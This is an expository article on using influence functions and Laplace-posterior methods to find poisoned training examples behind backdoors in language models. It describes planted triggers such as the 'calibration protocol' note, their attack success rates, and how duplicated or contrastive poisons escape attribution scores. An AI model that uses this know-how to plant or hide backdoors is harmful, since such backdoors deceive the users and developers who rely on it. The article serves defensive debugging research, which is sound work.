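# Using posterior approximations to find training data that supports unwanted behaviour

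## What it means for training data to support a behaviour

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a machine-learning model. Developers use it for debugging. When a model gives false or harmful answers, a few hundred examples among thousands or billions may be the cause, and one way to remove the behaviour is to delete them and retrain. Some attribution methods compare the internal activations that two inputs produce, others compare gradients, and influence functions estimate to first order how a behaviour would change if one example counted for slightly more or less in training. Bayesian methods start from the posterior, the probability distribution over the model's parameters given the data, and work out how it would change without certain examples. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large neural network, so these methods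 approximate it, most often with a Gaussian called the Laplace posterior. Few researchers have tested Laplace posteriors directly on unsafe behaviour, and much of the relevant evidence comes from related methods.

### A model that gives wrong answers on cue

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a small test case. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about eight billion parameters, on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. Of these, 4,000 were ordinary, and the other 1,000 carried a note that a "calibration protocol" was active. Of the questions with the note, 500 were labelled "Review Set" at the top of the prompt and came with a wrong answer, while 500 were labelled "Practice Set" and came with the right one. After training, the model gave the wrong answer on 80.9% of new Review Set questions with the note, but still got about 94%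 right when either the note or the Review Set label was missing. A developer who came across one of those wrong answers would want to find the 500 wrong-answer examples among the 5,000 and delete them.

A poisoned example is a training example that someone has inserted or altered to produce a behaviour the developer does not want. A backdoor is a behaviour that the model shows only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about capital cities correctly, but agrees with the user's suggested wrong answer when the phrase "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored behaviour appears, which is 0.809 for the science model. Researchers usually report it with clean accuracy, the share of untriggered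 inputs the model gets right, because an owner would soon notice an attack that made ordinary answers worse. Attackers have also used sentence structures, writing styles and paraphrasing by one specific model as triggers (*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, 2026).

### Support as a counterfactual

To ask which examples support the wrong answer is to ask what the model would do if it had never seen them. Write $q$ for the query, the input and output whose cause the developer is looking for, and $B(q;\theta)$ for the behaviour measure, a differentiable number such as a loss or a logit (the raw score the model gives a possible answer) that stands for the behaviour. Let $\hat\theta$ be the model as it is, and $\hat\theta_{-S}$ the model after the same training without a set of examples $S$. Then

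$$\text{effect of removing } S \;=\; B(q;\hat\theta_{-S}) - B(q;\hat\theta).$$

When $S$ supports the behaviour, the sign of the difference depends on the measure $B$. If $B$ is the loss on the wrong answer, deleting the examples that taught that answer raises the loss, so the difference is positive. If $B$ is the logit of the wrong answer, the same deletion lowers the logit, so the difference is negative.

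The definition is easy to state but very hard to use. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, considered the question for a single example and turned to influence functions because retraining for every candidate was too slow. For the science model, that retraining would take 5,000 fine-tuning runs. Finding influential sets of examples is far harder. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, point out that finding the most influential set of a given size is a combinatorial search, and there are more than $10^{700}$ ways to choose 500 examples out of 5,000.

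Retraining is also noisy, because the random seed determines details such as the order of the data, so the quantity of interest is an average over seeds. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) found that for a small image classifier, the seed caused 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of which half of the data to train on. For two fine-tuned language models, the ratios were only 0.19 and 0.39.

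### What a posterior adds

Every shortcut to the removal effect uses some of the following quantities.

| Quantity | Notation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | $\theta$ | The numbers that training adjusts; $\hat\theta$ are their final values |
| Loss | $\ell_i(\theta)$ | How badly the model with parameters $\theta$ predicts example $i$ |
| Gradient | $g_i = \nabla_\theta \ell_i(\hat\theta)$ | The direction in which a small step raises that loss fastest |
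| Curvature | $H = \sum_i \nabla^2_\theta \ell_i(\hat\theta)$ | How sharply the total loss bends as the parameters leave $\hat\theta$ |
| Prior | $p(\theta)$ | How plausible each parameter value was before any data |
| Posterior | $p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\, e^{-\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)}$ | How plausible each value is after the data $D$ |

The last line holds when the loss is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the desired output, as in ordinary language-model training. Each example then multiplies the posterior by a factor $e^{-\ell_i(\theta)}$, which is small wherever the parameters predict that example badly. The posterior therefore shows which parameter values the data have ruled out. Deleting examples means dividing out their factors, so values that only those examples had ruled out become plausible again. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (2023) does this with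 approximate posteriors by dividing out an approximation to each removed example's likelihood.

Suppose the response to the trigger depends on a single number $w$, and only the 500 poisoned examples provide information about $w$. Each is a noisy observation of $w$ with value 1 and noise variance 1, and the prior for $w$ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. With $n$ poisoned examples in the data, the posterior is a Gaussian with mean $n/(n+1)$ and variance $1/(n+1)$. All 500 together give a mean of 0.998 and a variance of 0.002. Deleting half of them only lowers the mean to 0.996 and raises the variance to 0.004. The mean drops to 0 and the variance returns to 1 only when all 500 are deleted.

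Deleting examples shifts the centre of the posterior and widens it. The shift predicts how the behaviour measure will change, and the widening shows how much the model's answer depended on the deleted examples. Tailor and colleagues base their score on the widening. The score, which they call information loss, is the rise in entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the model's output at the query when a set of examples is withheld. In the one-parameter case, this is half the logarithm of the ratio of the variances, about 0.35 nats for half of the poisons and 3.1 nats for all of them. Under their Gaussian regression model, the width does not depend on the labels. Five hundred correctly labelled examples with the same inputs would make the posterior over $w$ just as narrow, but centred on a different value. The score therefore picks out examples that bear on the query, whether or not there is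 anything wrong with them.

The example also shows why the definition above is about sets. Deleting one poison out of 500 moves the mean by about 0.000004. Adding up 500 such effects gives 0.002, but deleting all 500 poisons together moves the mean by 0.998.

### How researchers score a ranking

An attribution method usually returns a list of training examples, highest score first. When the researchers planted the poisons themselves, they can check the list. Take ten examples, three of them poisoned:

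| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | clean | poison | poison | clean | clean | poison | clean | clean | clean | clean |

Precision at $k$ is the share of the top $k$ examples that are poisons, and recall at $k$ is the share of all poisons that are in the top $k$. If there are three poisons and two are in the top five, precision at 5 is 2/5 and recall at 5 is 2/3. The reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first poison, so it is 1/2 if the first poison is in second place. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages this over queries. It doesn't depend on where the other poisons rank, so it can be high even when a method misses most of them. In a test by Tailor and colleagues on backdoored images, with 50 poisons to find for each query, an influence-function method had an MRR of 0.504 but a recall at 50 of 0.058,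 or about three poisons per query.

Two other metrics use the whole list. AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, is roughly the average of the precision at each poison's position, which here is $(1/2 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3 = 0.56$. A random order scores about the share of poisons in the data, which is 0.3 here and 0.1 for the science model. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen poison ranks above a randomly chosen clean example. In the list above, the poison ranks higher in 16 of the 21 possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.76. A random order gives 0.5 however rare the poisons are. When poisons are rare, AUROC can make a ranking look more useful than it is. If a dataset of 10,000 examples has ten poisons, at positions 101 to 110, a developer who reads the top hundred finds none of them, but AUROC is still 0.99, while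 AUPRC is 0.05.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the linear datamodelling score (LDS) to test whether attribution scores predict what retraining does. It can be computed without planted poisons. The tester draws random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records the behaviour measure. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its examples' attribution scores. LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes, averaged over queries. For example, if four subsets have predicted values 5, 3, 2 and 1 for one query, and the retrained models give 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, the middle two are in the wrong order and the rank correlation is 0.8.

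Computing the linear datamodeling score (LDS) requires 100 to 500 trained models, according to Park and colleagues. Vary and colleagues trained 12,000 for their image benchmark, using 40 seeds for each of 300 subsets to average out noise from the random seed. LDS can also give a low score to a method that captures interactions between examples correctly, because it predicts the effect of a subset by adding up the scores of its individual examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports one predictor whose direct forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the retraining results but whose LDS was 0.386.

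LDS has another weakness for finding poisons, because the subsets are usually random halves of the data. If 500 of 5,000 examples are poisons, nearly every half contains between 220 and 280 of them, and none has close to zero. In the one-parameter case above, the behaviour does not change within that range. So although a high LDS is good evidence that a method predicts the effects of ordinary variation in the data, it is rather weak evidence that the method can find the set whose deletion would remove a backdoor.

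The removal-and-retraining test applies the definition of support directly, by deleting the flagged examples, training again, and checking whether the behaviour has changed. Li and colleagues deleted the 500 highest-ranked examples from their science data. Their best ranking came from TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over several training checkpoints, with the logit of the wrong answer as the behaviour measure. Deleting its top 500 examples reduced the attack success rate from 0.809 to 0.053, and deleting the 500 true poisons reduced it to 0.050. Deleting 500 random examples left it at 0.809, so the smaller dataset did not cause the drop.

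With the loss over the whole response instead, TracIn found half of the poisons on average, and the attack success rate after retraining averaged 0.563 over three runs, with a spread of 0.354. Those figures are consistent with the backdoor remaining intact in two runs and disappearing in the third.

### Three tasks

Attribution papers use similar scores for three different jobs, and success at one says little about the others.

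The task so far has been to rank training data for a known bad output. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) uses the usual setup. It adds the prefix "TY" to 5% of 5,000 instruction-following examples and alters the sentiment of their responses. The fine-tuned model then shows the altered sentiment on a test prompt, and the method has to find the poisoned examples from that one observation. The ranking depends heavily on the known output. On the science model, TracIn had an AUPRC of 0.872 when Li and colleagues gave it a triggered question with the wrong answer. When they gave it the same question without the trigger and with the correct answer, it scored 0.165, not far above the 0.105 of a random order.

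A developer who screens a dataset has no bad output to start from, so the score has to come from the training examples alone. One candidate is the size of each example's gradient, on the idea that odd examples change the model more. Li and colleagues found that this gave an AUPRC of 0.115 on their backdoor, which is almost useless. It may be more promising to find the trigger some other way. A developer who has the trigger can produce the bad output at will and then ask which data caused it, which turns screening into the first job. Khilar recovered a token of the trigger phrase from the weights of 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoored models, without running them, though an attacker who trained against the method could defeat it without giving anything up.

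Run-time flagging ranks incoming inputs to find those that trigger a hidden behaviour, so that they can be blocked or sent to a person. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests this on backdoored language models and reports AUROC for separating triggered prompts from clean ones, rather than poisoned training examples from clean ones. A detector can do this very well without identifying which training examples to delete.

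### Poisons that do nothing and clean data that matters

Even in the first task, a method can find real poisons without finding a set that the behaviour depends on. On the science data, gradient similarity at a single checkpoint, using the wrong answer's logit as the measure, ranked about 110 real poisons in its top 500. When Li and colleagues deleted that top 500 and retrained, the attack success rate fell from 0.809 to 0.795. The 390 or so poisons still in the training data were enough to teach the backdoor.

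Examples that don't show a behaviour can also support it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned the original model on these lists, and it never answered in German. Then they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The fine-tuned model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the control prompts. Longer training on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect. They attribute the result to contrast. When every example contains both the task and Michael's name, the model doesn't learn to link German to the name. The added lists contain the task without his name, which lets the model learn that link.

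Under the removal definition, the 100,000 clean lists support the behaviour as much as the 5,000 poisoned ones do, because deleting either group reduces the rate from 72% to zero. Someone screening the examples one at a time would find only lists of numbers, with no German.

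## Predicting removal from a Laplace posterior

When a posterior is Gaussian, deleting training examples from it takes only subtraction. The one-parameter backdoor shows this most clearly with nine poisons instead of 500, because the arithmetic is then easy to check by hand. The model's response to the trigger is $wx$, and every poison has input $x=1$ and target $y=1$. The noise and the prior for $w$ are the same as before, each with a precision (the inverse of variance) of 1. The log posterior is

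$$-\tfrac12 w^2 - \tfrac12\cdot 9\,(w-1)^2 \;=\; -\tfrac12\cdot 10\,w^2 + 9w + \text{const},$$

which belongs to a Gaussian with precision 10 and mean 9/10. Training therefore gives a fitted weight of 0.9, with a variance of 0.1.

### Removal as subtraction

The 10 and the 9 on the right-hand side are the precision and the precision times the mean. Apart from a factor of −½ on the precision, these are the natural parameters of the Gaussian, and contributions to them from different sources add up. The prior contributes 1 to the precision and 0 to the product, and each poison contributes 1 to both. Deleting one poison leaves 9 and 8, so the mean falls by 0.0111 to 8/9. Deleting all nine leaves 1 and 0, which is the prior, so the weight falls from 0.9 to 0.

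Nickl, Xu and colleagues prove in *The Memory Perturbation Equation* that the same subtraction is exact whenever the prior and the likelihoods share one exponential-family form. For example, with a Beta prior on a coin's bias, the natural parameters are counts of heads and tails, and deleting an observed head lowers the heads count by one.

A neural network's likelihood is not Gaussian in its parameters, so here the subtraction needs two approximations. The Laplace posterior replaces the true posterior with $\mathcal N(\hat\theta, H^{-1})$, whose centre is the trained model and whose covariance is the inverse curvature. (From here on, $H$ includes the precision of the prior as well as the curvature of the loss on the data.) The second approximation replaces the loss of each deleted example with a quadratic that has the same slope $g_i$ and curvature $H_i$ at $\hat\theta$:

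$$\ell_i(\theta) \approx \ell_i(\hat\theta) + g_i^\top(\theta-\hat\theta) + \tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H_i(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

Such an example contributes $H_i$ to the precision and $H_i\hat\theta - g_i$ to the precision times the mean. Subtracting both contributions for every example in a set $S$ gives

$$H_{-S} = H - \sum_{i\in S} H_i, \qquad H_{-S}\,\hat\theta_{-S} = H\hat\theta - \sum_{i\in S}(H_i\hat\theta - g_i),$$

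and putting the first equation into the second gives the predicted shift:

$$\hat\theta_{-S}-\hat\theta \;\approx\; \Big(H-\sum_{i\in S}H_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in S} g_i .$$

This is a Newton step on the remaining data, the jump an optimiser would make if the remaining loss were exactly quadratic. For the nine poisons, each gradient is $0.9-1=-0.1$, so the gradients add to −0.9, and the remaining curvature is $10-9=1$. The predicted shift is −0.9, which is right. To predict the change in a behaviour measure $B$ rather than in the parameters, one multiplies the shift by the gradient of $B$.

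The memory-perturbation equation itself is more general. It builds on the Bayesian learning rule, a framework in which Newton's method, Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) all appear as ways of updating the natural parameters $\lambda$ of an approximate posterior. The estimated effect of deleting $S$ is

$$\lambda_{-S}-\lambda \;\approx\; \rho\sum_{j\in S}\tilde g_j(\lambda),$$

where $\rho$ is the learning rate, usually 1 for this purpose, and $\tilde g_j$ is the natural gradient of example $j$'s expected loss, meaning the ordinary gradient rescaled by the geometry of the posterior. In effect the equation takes the training step for the deleted examples in reverse. Each algorithm therefore gets its own sensitivity measure. For Newton's method it is $H^{-1}g_i$. For Adam it is the gradient divided by a running estimate of its typical size. For plain SGD it is the gradient with no curvature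 at all, which is the quantity that TracIn tracks. None of these measures requires training to have reached a minimum, and Nickl and colleagues recommend the one that matches the algorithm in use.

### The influence function as a slope

Suppose that instead of deleting the examples in $S$, a developer lowers their weight in training from 1 to $1-\varepsilon$. In Bayesian terms this divides the posterior by each example's likelihood raised to the power $\varepsilon$, and the same subtraction gives

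$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta \;\approx\; \varepsilon\Big(H-\varepsilon\sum_{i\in S} H_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in S} g_i .$$

Full deletion is $\varepsilon=1$. The influence function is the slope of this curve at $\varepsilon=0$, where the change in curvature does not yet have an effect. For a single example, this slope is $H^{-1}g_i$. Nickl and colleagues prove that their equation reduces to this expression when the posterior is the Laplace posterior and gradients at $\hat\theta$ replace averages over the posterior.

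The usual derivation does not mention a posterior. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, set it out for a loss that is strictly convex. At the end of training the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, and it has to stay zero as the weight of example $i$ changes:

$$\nabla L(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) - \varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0 .$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}-g_i=0$, so the slope is $H^{-1}g_i$. By the chain rule, the predicted effect of deletion on the behaviour measure is $\nabla B^\top H^{-1}g_i$. Papers that raise an example's weight instead of lowering it get the opposite sign. Anyone who computes influence functions is therefore implicitly using a Laplace posterior.

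For one poison, the influence function predicts a change of $-0.1/10=-0.0100$, which is quite close to the true change of −0.0111. For all nine, the influences add up to −0.09, but the true change is −0.9. The curve shows why the prediction misses 90% of the change. The fitted weight falls by only 0.08 when all nine poisons are at half weight, and by 0.43 when they are at a tenth of their weight. The remaining 0.47 comes from removing the last tenth. The influence function uses only the slope at the start of this path, which is 0.09, but the slope rises to 9 by the end.

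| Poisons deleted | Fitted weight after retraining | True change | Summed influence functions | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.889 | −0.0111 | −0.0100 | −0.0111 |
| 3 | 0.857 | −0.0429 | −0.0300 | −0.0429 |
| 6 | 0.750 | −0.1500 | −0.0600 | −0.1500 |
| 8 | 0.500 | −0.4000 | −0.0800 | −0.4000 |
| 9 | 0.000 | −0.9000 | −0.0900 | −0.9000 |

In this model, the summed influence functions recover a fraction of the true effect equal to the fraction of the curvature that remains after the deletion. Deleting all nine poisons leaves a tenth of the curvature, so the estimate is a tenth of the true effect. A stronger prior makes the estimate more accurate but also weakens the backdoor. If the prior precision were 100, the summed influences would recover 92% of the effect of deleting all nine poisons, but the fitted weight before the deletion would be only 0.083, so the backdoor would barely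 exist.

### When subtracting the curvature is enough

The Newton step is exact in the table because the loss is quadratic, which makes the true posterior Gaussian. This is true of linear models with Gaussian noise but not of neural networks. The Newton step is inexact even with the logistic loss that ordinary classifiers use. Suppose each of the nine poisons has loss $\log(1+e^{-w})$ and the prior stays the same. The fitted weight is then 1.561. Deleting eight poisons and refitting lowers it to 0.401, a change of −1.160. The Newton step predicts −1.214, about 5% too much, and the summed influence functions predict −0.606, about half the actual change.

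*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) derives how these errors grow for logistic regression on random Gaussian inputs. With $n$ examples, $d$ parameters and $k$ random deletions, the average error of the Newton step grows as $kd/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average gap between the Newton step and the influence function grows as $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$. When there are many more parameters than deletions, the influence function's error is therefore larger than the Newton step's by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/k}$.

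Poisons are not a random set, though. If an adversary picks the set and $k$ is much larger than $d$, the Newton step's error and its gap from the influence function both grow as $k^2/n^2$, so the theory no longer shows an advantage over the influence function. The theorem also assumes that $k$ and $d$ are far smaller than $\sqrt n$, whereas large networks often have more parameters than training examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect an abrupt change outside the range they analyse, but that is a conjecture about convex models.

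The Newton step also takes a lot of compute because it requires a new inverse for every candidate set, whereas a developer can invert $H$ once and use that inverse to score every example individually. Under the Newton step, a set's score doesn't equal the sum of its members' scores, so the highest-scoring examples might not form the most influential set.

In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) compromise by computing the Newton step for each example separately and adding the results. In linear and logistic regression, this multiplies each influence function by $1/(1-h_i)$, where the leverage $h_i$ is the share of the curvature that example $i$ contributes in its own direction. They tested this with logistic regression on five datasets of images, emails and sounds, deleting between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. Influence functions typically underestimated the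 effect of deletion, while the rescaled version mostly matched retraining. On photographs of cats and dogs, influence functions also ranked the deleted sets in the wrong order.

They also ran a small poisoning test, in which they gave a test image the wrong label, added it to a training set of cars and trucks, and estimated how deleting it would change the model's prediction for that image. Rescaling brought the estimate much closer to the true change. But each test involved one poison, and the rescaling corrects only for the curvature that an example supplies by itself. In the nine-poison model, $h_i$ is 0.1, so each influence grows from −0.0100 to −0.0111, which is correct for deleting one poison. The nine influences add up to −0.1, but the true change from deleting all nine is −0.9. The supporting theorem assumes that different examples have nearly perpendicular gradients and curvatures,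 but those of copied poisons point the same way. Its guarantee covers deleting at most four of the nine poisons. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect the method to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

### Error times variance

For squared error and cross-entropy, an example's gradient is the gradient of the model's output multiplied by the prediction error $e_i$, the prediction minus the label. Putting this into the influence function gives the predicted change in the model's output on example $i$ when that example is deleted:

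$$f_i(\hat\theta_{-i})-f_i(\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\underbrace{\nabla f_i^\top H^{-1}\nabla f_i}_{v_i}\;e_i .$$

Here $v_i$ is the variance of the output under the Laplace posterior, with the network treated as linear near $\hat\theta$. The model is most sensitive to examples that it gets wrong and is unsure about. Nickl and colleagues find the same product of variance and error for Gaussian posteriors in general. For one of the nine poisons, the variance is 0.1 and the error is −0.1, which gives −0.01 again. For a different query $q$, the covariance $v_{qi}$ between the outputs on $q$ and $i$ replaces the variance. *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance* (2023) shows that the influence function of a posterior average is a posterior covariance, which can be estimated from posterior samples without inverting any matrix.

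Multiplying the error by the variance makes it harder to find the examples behind a backdoor that the model has learned well. With $n$ identical poisons, the size of the error and the variance are both $1/(n+1)$. One poison gives a fitted weight of 0.5 and an influence of −0.25. Nine give a weight of 0.9 and an influence of −0.01 each. An attacker who adds copies therefore strengthens the backdoor while shrinking each copy's score, but a single mislabelled example that the model did not fit can keep a large error.

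Nickl and colleagues tested the estimates on three small image classifiers, with about 62,000, 546,000 and 895,000 parameters. They deleted one training example at a time and retrained after each deletion. They did this for 1,000 examples each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), and for 100 from CIFAR-10 (photographs). The estimates correlated well with the true changes and roughly preserved their order. Most examples had almost no effect, and those with large effects were often ambiguous or possibly mislabelled. Each retraining run started from the already trained model, which tests whether the posterior describes the neighbourhood of that model and is an easier test than retraining from scratch.

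They got similar results for groups of 16 and 64 examples. For the group of 16, which came from a set of handwritten 3s and 5s, they could ignore the covariances between group members without losing much accuracy. Doing the same for the nine poisons would make the estimate much less accurate, because every covariance is as large as the variances. Removing all nine lowers the output on each by 0.9. The first-order estimate of that drop is 0.09 with covariances and 0.01 without them.

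The experiment closest to removing a whole behaviour deleted an entire class from Fashion-MNIST. The estimated loss on the deleted class tracked the retrained model's overall test loss. *Shirt* and *Pullover* were the most sensitive classes, and *Bag* and *Trousers* were the least. The estimate used a single example's gradient instead of the class's summed gradient, so it is better evidence about which classes are most sensitive than about the size of the effects.

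The remaining experiments used the scores to predict test loss. The sum of the estimated leave-one-out losses almost perfectly matched the test loss across different strengths of regularisation. During training, the match was good for an optimiser that maintains its own posterior variance. For SGD, it was poor with a diagonal approximation to the curvature and better with K-FAC, a richer approximation, though K-FAC also did worse once the model overfitted. The posterior's usefulness therefore seems to depend on how well $H$ is approximated, which is itself difficult at the scale of language models. None of the experiments included poisoned training data.

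### Information loss

The change in the posterior's width gives a second score, the information loss of Tailor and colleagues. For a Gaussian it is

$$\text{IL}(S;q)=\tfrac12\log\frac{v_q(D\setminus S)}{v_q(D)},$$

where $v_q$ is the variance of the model's output at the query, given the data in brackets. Deleting one of the nine poisons raises the variance from 1/10 to 1/9, a loss of 0.053 nats. Deleting all nine raises it to 1, a loss of 1.15 nats. Adding up nine single losses would give only 0.47, so the score registers that the poisons back each other up.

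In the one-parameter model, the ratio inside the logarithm is also the factor by which the summed influence functions underestimate the effect of removal. It is 1.11 for one poison and 10 for all nine. So even a developer who prefers influence functions can use a large information loss as a sign that the first-order estimate for the set is too small.

A trained network gives one definite output for each input, so some model of uncertainty has to supply the variance. Tailor and colleagues treat the network as linear in its parameters around $\hat\theta$. If the parameters have a Gaussian distribution, the outputs on any collection of inputs are then jointly Gaussian too, which makes the network a Gaussian process. With $J(x)$ for the gradient of the output on $x$, the covariance of two outputs before any data is

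$$k(x,x')=J(x)\,J(x')^\top .$$

This function is the neural tangent kernel, here computed at the trained parameters rather than at initialisation. After observing a set $A$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance at the query is

$$v_q(A)=k_{qq}-k_{qA}\,(K_A+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_{Aq}.$$

The subscripts indicate the kernel's values for the query and the examples in $A$, and $K_A$ contains the values for all pairs in $A$. In the nine-poison model every kernel value is 1, so the formula gives the correct value, $1-9/10=0.1$. Classification has no such noise variance, so Tailor and colleagues recast it as regression on the class labels and use held-out data to choose $\sigma^2$ from values between $10^{-6}$ and $10^6$. The noise variance then acts as damping, since a larger value gives the data less weight relative to the prior.

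### Searching for a set

Computing the information loss of one set is feasible, but trying every set is not. The greedy method finds the example whose removal raises the variance most, removes it, updates the variances and repeats. At each step it picks the example $x$ with the largest value of

$$\frac{v_{xq}^2}{\sigma^2-v_x},$$

where the variances and the covariance are those given all the data not yet removed. This has two drawbacks. It needs the posterior for nearly the whole dataset, and it comes with no guarantee that the set it finds is close to the best one.

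Tailor and colleagues therefore also propose information gain, which is the fall in uncertainty at the query if the model trained on $S$ and nothing else. For all nine poisons the gain equals the loss, 1.15 nats, because no other example provides information about $w$. But the first poison added gains 0.347 nats, the second 0.203 and the ninth 0.053, whereas the first poison deleted loses 0.053 nats and the last loses 0.347. A greedy search on information gain therefore gives lower scores to further copies of a poison it has already found, and may choose other examples that still add information. Deleting a backdoor requires finding every copy, so information loss suits that task better. Information gain is better for choosing a small but varied training set. A network retrained on 500 CIFAR-10 images chosen by information gain reached 35.3% accuracy, against 30.8% for a random choice, and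 information loss did markedly worse than information gain.

When the noise variance is large, the two scores agree. Both approach

$$\frac{\lVert k_{Sq}\rVert^2}{2\,k_{qq}\,\sigma^2},$$

where $k_{Sq}$ lists the kernel values between the query and each example in $S$. With $\sigma^2=1$, one of the nine poisons has a gain of 0.347 and a loss of 0.053. With $\sigma^2=100$ the figures are 0.0050 and 0.0046. In a test on two classes of CIFAR-10, sets chosen by information gain captured nearly all the information loss of sets chosen directly for it once $\sigma^2$ reached $10^4$. This agreement has a price. The formula contains only inner products of output gradients and no curvature. At high noise the method turns into a squared form of gradient similarity, and the posterior has very little to do with the ranking.

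Tailor and colleagues also say that information gain is submodular, meaning that an example never adds more to a set than to a subset of it. Greedy search would then be guaranteed to reach at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. Submodularity holds for the nine identical poisons but not in general. Suppose the model has a task weight and a trigger weight, each with prior variance 1, and the noise variance is 1. The query depends only on the trigger weight, a poison depends on the sum of both weights, and a clean example depends only on the task weight. Alone, the clean example leaves the variance at the query unchanged at 1, so its gain is zero. The poison alone lowers the variance to 0.667. Adding the clean example to the poison lowers it further to 0.6, a gain of 0.053 nats.

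Clarke and colleagues' German-answering model probably works in a similar way, with the lists for other users serving as the clean example. Greedy search can still credit such examples once it has found the poisons, but the 63% guarantee does not cover these cases.

Memory is the remaining obstacle. For a model with eight billion parameters, the gradients of 5,000 examples contain 40 trillion numbers. Random projection shrinks each gradient by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix with far fewer rows than columns, which approximately preserves inner products. Tailor and colleagues use 4,096 rows for images and 20,480 for the language model BERT. With 4,096 rows, the 5,000 gradients would shrink to about 20 million numbers.

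The fastest variant also drops the denominator from the greedy rule for information gain. At each step, it picks the example whose projected gradient has the largest squared inner product with a query vector, then removes from that vector the part that the chosen examples already explain. Vector databases are built for this kind of search, so the method need not scan the whole dataset at every step. Dropping the denominator overrates examples on which the model is very uncertain, but the variant stayed close to exact information gain in the CIFAR-10 test.

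### For or against the behaviour

Suppose the training set contains the nine poisons and one correction, an example that has the trigger but the right answer ($x=1$ and $y=0$). The fitted weight is now 9/11, or 0.818. Deleting a poison lowers it to 0.8, but deleting the correction raises it to 0.9 and makes the backdoor worse. The information loss is 0.048 nats for each of the ten examples, because they all narrow the posterior by the same amount.

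The greedy rules ignore the labels, which is a serious limitation for finding data that supports unwanted behaviour. They also square the covariance, which removes its sign. Restoring the sign would not be enough, because a poison and a correction with the same input have the same covariance with the query and can only be distinguished by the error $e_i$.

The tests of information loss mostly avoid the problem. One test deleted the top-ranked examples for a correctly classified query, retrained, and counted how often the query became misclassified. The information scores did better than every other method on Fashion-MNIST and slightly better than TRAK on CIFAR-10. On a language task with BERT, an influence-function method was strongest when few examples were deleted. But all methods could choose only from training examples with the query's label. Most of these already support the prediction,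 so a score could do well without showing whether an example supports or opposes it. Tailor and colleagues note that this restriction may have helped their scores. In their backdoor test, information loss found nearly every poison, but every triggered training image had the attacker's label, so there were no correctly labelled triggered images to confuse with poisons. The science model of Li and colleagues would be a harder case, because 500 of its examples combine the "calibration protocol" note with the right answer.

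Relative influence also reduces the role of the label but keeps the sign. Barshan and colleagues wanted to explain predictions to users and found that influence functions kept returning the same outliers and mislabelled examples. They therefore asked which example changes the query's loss most for a given change to the model. They divide the influence by $\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert$ if the limit is on the change in the parameters, and by $\sqrt{g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i}$ if it is on the expected squared change in the loss. The second choice ranks examples by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the query's, using the inner product defined by $H^{-1}$.

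The effect is large. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the five most positively influential examples for each came from a pool of 4,869 training images, and the model gave the correct labels of those images an average probability of 0.511. Ranking by relative influence instead gave a pool of 26,430 images, with an average probability of 0.928. Barshan and colleagues point out that someone debugging a model may well want the high-loss examples. Those would include poisons that are few and badly fitted. Normalisation should help when the poisons are many and well fitted, because they would not be among the high-loss examples.

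Tailor and colleagues show that the errors in the second version cancel for a model with one output and Gauss-Newton curvature. They conclude that this version does not depend on the label. Its size does not, but its sign does, because $e_i/\sqrt{e_i^2}$ is +1 or −1 depending on whether the prediction is above or below the label. With the loss on the wrong answer as the behaviour measure, each of the nine poisons has a cosine of +1 and the correction has a cosine of −1.

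A Bayesian score can have a sign as well. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, start from a set of failures $F$ paired with their correct answers. They define a training set's responsibility as the rise in the log-probability of those correct answers when the set is deleted. Instead of computing a new posterior for every candidate, they update the posterior once, on the failures, and score each training example $z$ by

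$$\mathbb E_{p(\theta\mid D)}[\log p(z\mid\theta)]-\mathbb E_{p(\theta\mid D,F)}[\log p(z\mid\theta)].$$

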